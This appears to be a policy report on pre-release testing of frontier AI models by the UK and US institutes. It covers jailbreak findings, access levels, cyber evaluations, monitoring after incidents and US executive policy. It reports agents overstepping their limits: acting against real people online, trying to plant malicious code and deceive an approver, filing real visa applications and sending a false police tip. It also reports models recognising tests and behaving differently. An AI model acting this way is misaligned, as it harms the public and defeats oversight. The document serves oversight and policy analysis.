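AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so it also measures how much effort a successful attack takes. In one comparison of two models released only six months apart, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. That much effort would deter many casual users but might not stop a patient group, particularly since AISI published an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks in February 2026.

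AISI reports its findings to the developer, ideally while there is still time to act on them. A developer can't fix a jailbreak without knowing how it works, but AISI does not want to reveal all its methods, because the developer might then learn to pass the test without making the model safer. In 2024 AISI was still deciding how much to share and how to tell developers about findings related to national security.

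Checking the fix is the least documented step. Suppose AISI finds a jailbreak that hides a request in code, and the developer blocks that code. The same attack would now fail, making the fix look complete, but a version with a few symbols changed might still work. A proper retest needs new attacks, which take more time when the release date is close. AISI has not published a standard procedure for this or said how often it retests a fix before release.

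AISI also shares its findings with the government, though mostly in private. In a written answer from March 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said that AISI works with the national security community and other government experts. If AISI warned officials before release that a new model was good at attacking old industrial equipment, they could have a few weeks to alert the companies that use that equipment. There is no public record of how often AISI has given such warnings before a release or what officials did about them.

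### The joint tests of late 2024

The UK and US institutes published unusually full accounts of two early tests they ran together in late 2024. The models are long out of date, but the reports still show how the method works.

The US and UK institutes' first joint test was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had access to the model and gave Anthropic their findings before it came out on 22 October 2024, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Although the test was called joint, the two institutes ran separate tests and shared what they learned. For biology, they published only the American results.

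The tests covered biology, cybersecurity, software development and safeguards. On AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, the model succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 29% for the best other model in the comparison. On software engineering, it scored 66%, compared with 64% for the best other model. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio risks and broken guardrails* notes that, with access to biology software, the model matched human experts on some research tasks and occasionally beat them.

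Both institutes got past the tested version of the safeguards in most cases, using jailbreaks that anyone could find online. This was probably the most useful result for the public, since it required no secret technique. The US institute cautioned in NIST's overview, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, that the findings were preliminary and that the testers had limited time and resources.

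In the other test, US AISI and UK AISI evaluated "a version of" o1, an OpenAI model that wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered. They again ran independent tests and gave OpenAI their initial findings before release. Their technical report covers biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The US and UK institutes disagreed on whether o1 outperformed earlier models on cyber tasks. In the US institute's tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The UK's AISI used 47 challenges, some of them private. o1 solved 36% of those at apprentice level, while the best comparison model solved 46%. Different tasks, tools and prompts could easily explain the disagreement, so both results could be correct. If only one institute had tested o1, readers would have been much more confident about its abilities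 than the evidence justified.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

By 2026 the models were far more capable and AISI's tests were much harder. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and made it available only to selected organisations because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. AISI published its results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

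*That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says AISI had early access to the model. AISI's own account does not give the date or terms of that access. Its results came out before any general release, but it is unclear whether testing began before Anthropic's partners had the model.

Staff began with capture-the-flag tasks. They gave each model up to 50 million tokens on the harder levels and averaged the results over five runs. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert level. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

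Next, AISI ran the model on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the token limit, so AISI expected it to score higher with more tokens.

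The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview could complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often it would succeed. A model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly finish three out of ten. The average number of steps completed is more informative because failed attempts also count towards it.

The model did not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this failure showed little about the model's ability to attack the equipment itself, because the model got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers.

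AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access and told it to. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the test ranges had no security staff fighting back and few defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company with a competent security team might have noticed the attack at step five. For companies without such a team, AISI recommended standard precautions, such as installing updates promptly, controlling who has access and keeping logs.

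The April results were out of date within about a month. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that had the same name. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, given so few attempts, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

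In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*). AISI built harder ranges in response, but by December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of them (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*).

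### Does testing change what developers release?

There is good evidence that AISI's work has led developers to fix particular weaknesses. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on its protections against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes and others to better-trained filters. Anthropic said the same month that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, and that it had restructured its safeguards against the whole class of attack in response. These accounts are fairly persuasive because a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

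The official figures are harder to use. DSIT's overview of the year counts the models AISI tested, which shows how much testing the institute did but not what changed as a result. In its review of 2025, AISI reported "dozens of vulnerabilities" from biosecurity red teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic, including new universal jailbreaks, and 62,000 from a separate exercise on AI agents with the security company Grey Swan. These totals can't be used to compare the systems' safety, because they depend on how many people attack a system, for how long, and whether variants of the same trick are counted separately. Vulnerabilities also differ in severity, so one universal jailbreak for biological weapons could matter more than thousands of ways to make a shopping agent buy the wrong product.

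The government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents AISI's tests as a way to get weaknesses fixed before people widely use a model. But according to the accompanying *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI tests models both before and after deployment. A fix made after launch is still useful, but it does not show that pre-release testing worked. To judge that, an outsider would need to know when AISI reported each serious weakness, when the developer fixed it, and whether AISI tried to break the fix.

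Even those dates would not show what the developer would have done without AISI. Large developers employ their own red teams and pay other outsiders to look for weaknesses, so they might have found some of the same problems a week later. The 40-fold increase in the effort needed for a jailbreak is also hard to attribute to AISI. Its advice may have contributed, but so may a bigger safety budget or a better filter that the company was already building.

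Fixing a safeguard is also a much smaller decision than delaying a launch. None of these accounts describes a developer postponing or cancelling a release because of what AISI found. AISI may never have found anything that warranted either, or a company may have changed its plans without disclosing it.

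## How much access do testers get, and how is it kept secure?

How much a tester can find depends on the access the developer gives it. AISI asks for a version of each model without refusal training, but a developer could offer much less, such as an ordinary customer account, or much more, up to the model's weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the options into three groups. With black-box access, a tester can send requests to the model and read its responses. Grey-box access also lets the tester see some of the model's internal workings and train it further. With white-box access, a tester can inspect and change everything inside the model.

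### From a customer account to the weights

A model that fails a test of whether it can help someone make a nerve agent may lack the knowledge, or it may have failed for one of several other reasons. Testers need different kinds of access to rule those out.

A tester with ordinary access through an app or a programming interface can find out what a customer could get the model to do, which is enough to find many jailbreaks. But the nerve agent result would be almost worthless, because the tester could not tell whether the model lacked the answer or a filter had blocked it. Developers also limit how many requests an account can make, which may leave too few results for reliable statistics.

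If a version without safeguards also fails a task, the tester can rule out refusal as the cause and has much better evidence that the model lacks the ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute can switch off developers' cyber filters because it is a trusted testing partner.

A model's written reasoning can show why it got a particular result. In the nerve agent test, the reasoning might contain a correct method, followed by a decision to give a wrong one because the model suspected it was being tested. A tester who saw only the answer would have recorded that the model lacked the skill. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden goals, had a similar worry about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in testing, but as Charnock and colleagues note, it may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Written reasoning may also be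 getting less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. It lets a tester find out what a determined user could turn the model into, which matters most if customers will be able to fine-tune it themselves or download the weights. In October 2026 AISI published a study of filtering training data as a safeguard for open-weight protein models. The filtering was effective but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, a weakness that a tester who could only send requests to the models would have missed.

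Grey-box access can also include the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. This saves a lot of time when a dangerous answer is rare. If a model produces a particular answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With access to the probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely that answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for it to appear.

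Internal documents and conversations with staff help a tester check the developer's claims. METR once asked OpenAI whether the company's internal results contradicted METR's, and OpenAI said they did not. This was useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. With the full internal reports, a tester could see whether the company had used a weaker method or left out an awkward result. OpenAI and Anthropic have shared more about their safeguards, giving the UK and US institutes details of how their filters work and of known weaknesses.

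Some claims cannot be checked from outside a developer. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators would test, for example, whether it monitors every internal use of its models, which no number of requests to a model could establish. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

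Access to the weights allows the deepest tests. A tester can watch the activity inside the network while the model answers, change it, and see the effect. In the nerve agent case, this might reveal relevant knowledge that appears in neither the model's reasoning nor its answer. Researchers have used such methods on open models to find harmful behaviour that ordinary querying missed, but Charnock and colleagues found that no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model. The case for white-box testing of closed models therefore extrapolates from open ones, which is reasonable because developers build both kinds in much the same way. The tester could work through an interface to the developer's servers, or in the developer's offices, without taking the weights away.

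One kind of access often can't replace another. For example, a tester that can only send requests to a model could miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave), even with a complete description of the training data.

### What testers need and what they receive

Testers need enough time to make use of their access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. By AISI's 2024 estimates, that is enough for light automated tests but not for its standard ones. Even with three weeks, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed.

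Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three proposed levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including a version without safeguards and the written reasoning | Basic facts about training, plus details of safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and token probabilities | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in capability |
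| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days | Models whose release depends on the results |

By this standard, the Sonnet 4.5 test was too short even for AL1. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today without serious security risks, and note that companies have already provided parts of it, such as fine-tuning and token probabilities, at various times. But Charnock and colleagues had to rely on public documents, so AISI may have had deeper access to some models than those documents show.

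Longer tests take more of the developer's staff time, and the earlier a test starts, the more the model may change before release. A developer in a hurry can partly make up for a short test by giving testers deeper access, such as token probabilities, which provide reliable statistics from fewer runs. Extra documents help less because testers don't have time to read them.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

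Developers also hold back access because a tester could lose or misuse what it receives. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. The paper covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators, but most of the risks would be the same for an institute like AISI.

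Their Access–Risk Matrix is a grid. The rows are kinds of access, from sending requests to control of the computers that run the model. The columns are seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about how the company built the model to make a similar one
- manipulation of the model itself
- jailbreaks and other ways past its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
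- stolen passwords or other credentials
- access that continues after the test has ended

A further column covers weaponisation, meaning the use of the model to do real harm, which could follow from any of the others. Each cell has a rating of high, medium or low, or is blank. These are some of the ratings:

| Kind of access | Theft | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access after the test ends |
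|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests and reading outputs | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | Not rated | Low | High | Not rated |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |

The ability to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, because someone could remove its safety training or plant a backdoor. Sending requests is among the safest kinds of access, but it is still rated a medium risk for theft. With enough questions and answers, a competitor can train an imitation of the model, a technique called distillation.

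A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that the attack is likely. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and most of their real cases did not involve testing. The closest to testing is the case of Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. This is a good argument against sending out copies of the weights, but a weaker one against letting testers use them on the developer's own machines.

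The matrix has no column for conflicts of interest. This is a serious omission for judging how far to trust a test, because an evaluator that depends on a developer for future contracts or early access to models has a reason to be lenient. The proposed contracts do address a related problem, with non-compete clauses meant to stop an evaluator that works for several companies from carrying one company's methods to another. The matrix mostly measures what a developer could lose by granting access and leaves out what testers might miss if it refuses, although Hurel and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that tight restrictions weaken evaluations.

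They suggest technical, procedural and contractual protections against each risk. To prevent theft, the developer could keep the weights in a secure environment that allows no exports, both sides could review logs of each session, and the contract could require the tester to destroy its data afterwards. Passwords could expire automatically so that access doesn't outlast the test. The developer would handle the technical measures and share responsibility with the tester for most of the rest.

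The two sides would also need to agree on what the levels mean. Hurel and colleagues borrow the names AL1, AL2 and AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but move the model's raw written reasoning from AL1 to AL2. A developer that promised AL1 access could therefore withhold the reasoning and still claim to have kept its word.

### When the test itself causes the problem

The RUSI paper is mainly about harm that people might do with a tester's access, deliberately or by accident. It also mentions that a model may behave in ways its developer did not intend, a problem AISI had two months after RUSI published the paper.

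In late July 2026, while comparing two cyber ranges, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It found that in ten of those runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive a real person into approving it, but the person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and OpenAI reported that what its model had set up did not work.

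These figures imply that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. That is not a reliable estimate of the model's normal rate of misbehaviour, because the runs were not independent and the conditions were unusual. One agent left messages and materials online that later agents found and used. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and deliberately given the agents internet access, and it had not explicitly told them what they were prohibited from doing there, as Out-Law reports. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits, but in others the agent went outside the task even though it had the instructions it needed.

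AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* called the safeguards around such testing lax, and AISI's own account largely supports this. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

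AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before it would restart them. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made all three, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency:

- **Internet access:** staff must now justify it for each evaluation, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach.
- **Monitoring:** a system watches each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
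- **Test design:** staff assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that it can solve the task in the intended way.

AISI resumed most of its evaluations that week but described the work as a first phase. It had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so an agent tested with fewer tools under the new controls may look less dangerous than it is.

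Even in a safer test, a model may recognise that it is being tested. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent inside a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. AISI warned that an agent with this knowledge may behave differently from normal.

Developers have also started to ask more of their testers. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations after Claude models reached real systems during safety tests. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the company had restarted them by 31 August, with stricter requirements for the organisations that run them. Testers with poor security may now lose access.

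### What testers agree to keep secret

Deeper access usually comes with confidentiality terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could share its internal test reports under a non-disclosure agreement, or remove sensitive details that are not central to the results. The contracts that Hurel and colleagues propose would also require testers to tell the developer about any dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours. These contracts would legally protect research done in good faith, but would not guarantee a right to publish.

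Some of this secrecy is justified, but it means that the testers with the best evidence may have the least freedom to publish it. A researcher with a customer account can usually publish every prompt and answer, but may not know whether the model or a filter caused a failure. A tester who has studied the filter could explain exactly why it misses, say, one coded request in twenty, but under a strict agreement might publish only that they found "some weaknesses" and that the company has responded.

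Requiring testers to destroy data can permanently remove evidence they may need later. After the July incident, AISI began reviewing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, which it could not have done if it had deleted the transcripts after each test. Developers have good reason to worry about stored transcripts, particularly those that contain working attacks, but a secure archive would address most of that concern and still let testers re-examine the transcripts.

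AISI has not published the full terms of its agreements, so outsiders cannot tell how much they restrict it. The incident report shows that AISI can publish unwelcome news about named models, but it could hardly have kept that episode quiet, because the episode involved members of the public and AISI had to notify the people and organisations affected. A disappointing result from an ordinary test, known only to AISI and the developer, would be much easier to keep private.

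Testers could protect some of their freedom by agreeing in advance on a few facts they may always publish. Readers could use a line such as "black-box access, safeguards removed, five working days" to judge how much weight to give a clean result.

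## What does the United States government ask for before release?

No federal law requires a developer to let the US government test a model before release. The government asks for access through voluntary agreements with its testing centre, CAISSI. Since June 2026 it has also had a separate programme for models with strong hacking abilities, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying and cyber defence agency. In October a White House task force told developers they must report incidents involving their models, but set no penalty for failing to do so.

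### CAISSI's agreements with developers

CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial models. It leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on what NIST, its parent agency, calls "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American models with foreign ones and looks for backdoors in models from rival countries. Abroad, its job is "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", which is awkward for a testing body because finding a serious danger would also be an argument for regulation.

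OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the centre in 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Meta was not among these five companies but later attended White House talks on testing.

By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The total includes models that were already available, so it doesn't show how often the centre tests before release. Staff and computing power also limit the work. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told ABC 17 News that the centre has far less of both than the big technology companies, and that the new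 partnerships might give it more resources.

CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. NIST describes it as support for evaluating AI at the point of purchase. The agreement may give the centre more influence than its research agreements do, because federal agencies can decline to buy an untested model, while CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing one.

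### The executive order of June 2026

In May, the administration withdrew an earlier version of the order at the last minute, when technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). President Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model is covered, but must first consult other officials, including the heads of the White House cyber office and of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian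 networks. The director does not need their agreement.

This threshold depends on what a model can do. Earlier federal rules relied on the computing power used to train it, a measure that can miss a small but dangerous model. Developers can calculate computing power themselves, but they need the government's help to run a classified capability test, so they may not know whether a model is covered until the NSA tells them.

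The test also covers only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone grow a dangerous virus could fall outside the order, and the federal government would then have to rely on CAISI's agreements.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also together choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. This is meant to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might get covered models.

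Government access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk, which is the danger that someone with permission to use the model leaks or steals it. The order also calls for limits on how the government uses a model, but leaves the details to the framework. These limits could be the most important protection, because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that the agency has used Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A developer might accept the first use but object to the second.

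Section 3(c) addresses the industry's main fear by providing that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Defense One calls this a prohibition, which is slightly too strong. Officials cannot use this part of the order as authority for a licensing scheme, but Congress could still create one, and a president could replace the order.

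### A sample timeline

The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, not when the public does. Suppose a developer plans a general release on 17 March 2027 and wants its partners to have the model for two weeks before that. If the government takes the full 30 days, the schedule looks like this:

| Date | Step | Limits in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | The developer asks whether the model is covered, and the NSA director decides | No deadline for the decision |
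| 1 February | Government access begins | At most 30 days before partners receive the model |
| 3 March | Trusted partners receive the model | No minimum or maximum time before general release |
| 17 March | General release | No government approval needed |

The full 30 days would give government testers 21 working days, after allowing for a public holiday, just above the 20 that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that offered five days would still comply with the order. The full period is expensive for the developer, because it must have a nearly finished model more than six weeks before most customers can pay for it.

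Suppose that on 2 March the testers discover that the model can take over a type of pump controller used by thousands of water companies. They could warn the manufacturer, ask the developer to wait, or suggest giving the model to water companies first so those companies can look for the flaw. But they could not use the order to stop partners from getting the model the next day.

The order's 30 days end when partners get access, so it is unclear when they would end if a developer went straight to general release.

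### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the framework to these three and other companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

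The public has not seen the White House's AI framework. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. The White House could therefore publish the terms of access while keeping the tests secret, but it chose not to. Even the companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the final text and had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although the text sets out who may handle their most valuable products.

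Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for another *Scoop* (2026) that day. They said it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two terms. During the 30 days, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log everyone who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. The officials encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to the version they would release.

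Testing a nearly final model shows more accurately what customers will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find. If testers find a fault in week four of a review, while partners are waiting, the developer is much more likely to patch it quickly than to train the model further.

The vague definition may not matter much for the leading companies. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling developers they would know when they were making a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic probably do know, but a smaller company with one model that is unusually good at hacking might not. Axios's sources thought that many companies with less advanced systems would be left out anyway.

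The framework excludes all open-weight models, as Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) also reported, although the order itself does not exempt them. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was then promoting American open models as the technology the rest of the world should choose, so the exclusion fits the administration's trade policy better than its security policy.

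It is also unclear how much companies use the programme. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models", but named no developer that had provided an unreleased one. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

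### The Super Intelligence Force

The framework also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, which became a more pressing problem after several AI agents reached real systems during tests. In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under four officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

Its first case was minor. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic reported the episode to the government on 8 October.

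The next day the Force said in a statement that companies must disclose such incidents and repair any harm. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the statement as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

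The legal basis is doubtful. A president can direct federal agencies but generally needs authority from Congress to impose a duty on private companies. Congress has passed no law on AI incident reporting, although some states have. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Unless the Force can point to a similar statute, a company that didn't report would be more likely to anger the administration than to be fined.

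It also matters when the duty to report begins. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the company did not detect this until late September, and the police learned of it in early October. Anthropic may have acted promptly once it knew, but the police still complained of a delay of about two months. If the duty begins when a company discovers an incident, a company with poor monitoring can report very late and still claim to have complied. A useful rule would also have to set a standard for monitoring.

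The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk that will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair of the Force, will build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

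The administration's approach to legal liability has also shifted. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that in mid-October the administration was promoting liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which raised the question of who would pay when a model caused harm. In November the Force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent sells software and is not an ideal source on government policy, so the details of its account need caution.

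The reasoning behind the change is sound. American pilots can often avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they report it themselves, and aviation has learned a great deal from such reports. An AI company has similar reasons to keep quiet. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. But federal agencies can only promise restraint in their own enforcement. They cannot stop a state attorney general or an injured person from bringing a case, so a company's lawyers may still advise it to report as little as possible.

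### Guidance on incidents and uplift

The day after the Force's meeting, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten recommended practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and so compromises the limits its operator had placed on the task or on human oversight. The visa applications and AISI's July incident both seem to fit this definition.

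An agent that follows an attacker's instructions, perhaps hidden in a web page, does not count. The distinction is useful because an attacked company needs better protection against outsiders, whereas one whose agent strayed on its own needs to examine the agent's training, instructions and tools. The guidance also covers near misses.

The practices cover technical controls, staff training, monitoring, collecting evidence and shutting an agent down. Companies should keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, find the root cause of an incident, and strengthen their controls before letting the agent run again. AISI had done much of this after its own incident.

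The ninth of the ten practices in the agencies' guidance is to notify the government, and all ten are voluntary. A week earlier, the Force had called such reports an obligation. The Force's statement covers more kinds of incident, including hacks and jailbreaks, but both cover an agent that exceeds its task. A company with such an incident could reasonably read the guidance as a request and the Force's statement as an order. Michael's reporting system may settle whether reporting is required, but until then a cautious company would report.

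On 2 November NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May workshop about AI incidents that drew more than 400 people. The future work it describes includes updating NIST's general guidelines on cyber incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users.

On 24 November CAISSI published a draft on measuring uplift, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

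A common method would make developers' claims much easier to compare. Suppose two companies both report that their models give novices "limited uplift" in making a toxin. One compared a group using its model with a group using a search engine over two weeks. The other gave both groups an afternoon, too short for anyone to get far. The second result is much less reassuring, but a reader who saw only that phrase in the system cards would think the models equally safe. Developers could still ignore even a good standard, although a company that departed from it might at least have to explain why.

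### How voluntary is the programme?

The order describes the framework as voluntary and sets no penalty for staying out. Cooper and colleagues conclude that companies can choose when and how to take part. But as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute wrote, in a comment quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right that the NSA can designate a model without the company's consent, using a test the company cannot see. However, the order places no duty on the developer of a covered model, so the main harm to the developer would probably come from customers or insurers alarmed by the label.

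Several law firms expect the programme to become harder to refuse over time. Ropes & Gray argue that voluntary schemes tend to become a "de facto" standard once most of an industry joins. Suppose a criminal gang uses a new model to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The hospital's lawyers would ask why the developer had skipped a government test that its main competitors accepted, which could damage the developer's defence even though no law required the test.

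Commercial pressure could work faster than the courts. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. The Pentagon has already used its buying power against one developer. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax some limits on military use of its models, though a judge later temporarily blocked parts of that action. The dispute was not about testing, but any developer deciding whether to refuse the NSA will have noticed it. The NSA kept using Mythos under special arrangements, which shows that a company with a good enough model has some bargaining power.

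The lawyers' prediction is weaker because the framework is secret. A court would struggle to hold a developer to a standard that the developer was not allowed to read, and makers of open-weight models, which the framework leaves out, could hardly be faulted for not joining. So the pressure will probably be strongest on a few large companies that sell closed models to the federal government. They could legally refuse, but it would be unwise. The framework does seem voluntary for most other developers.

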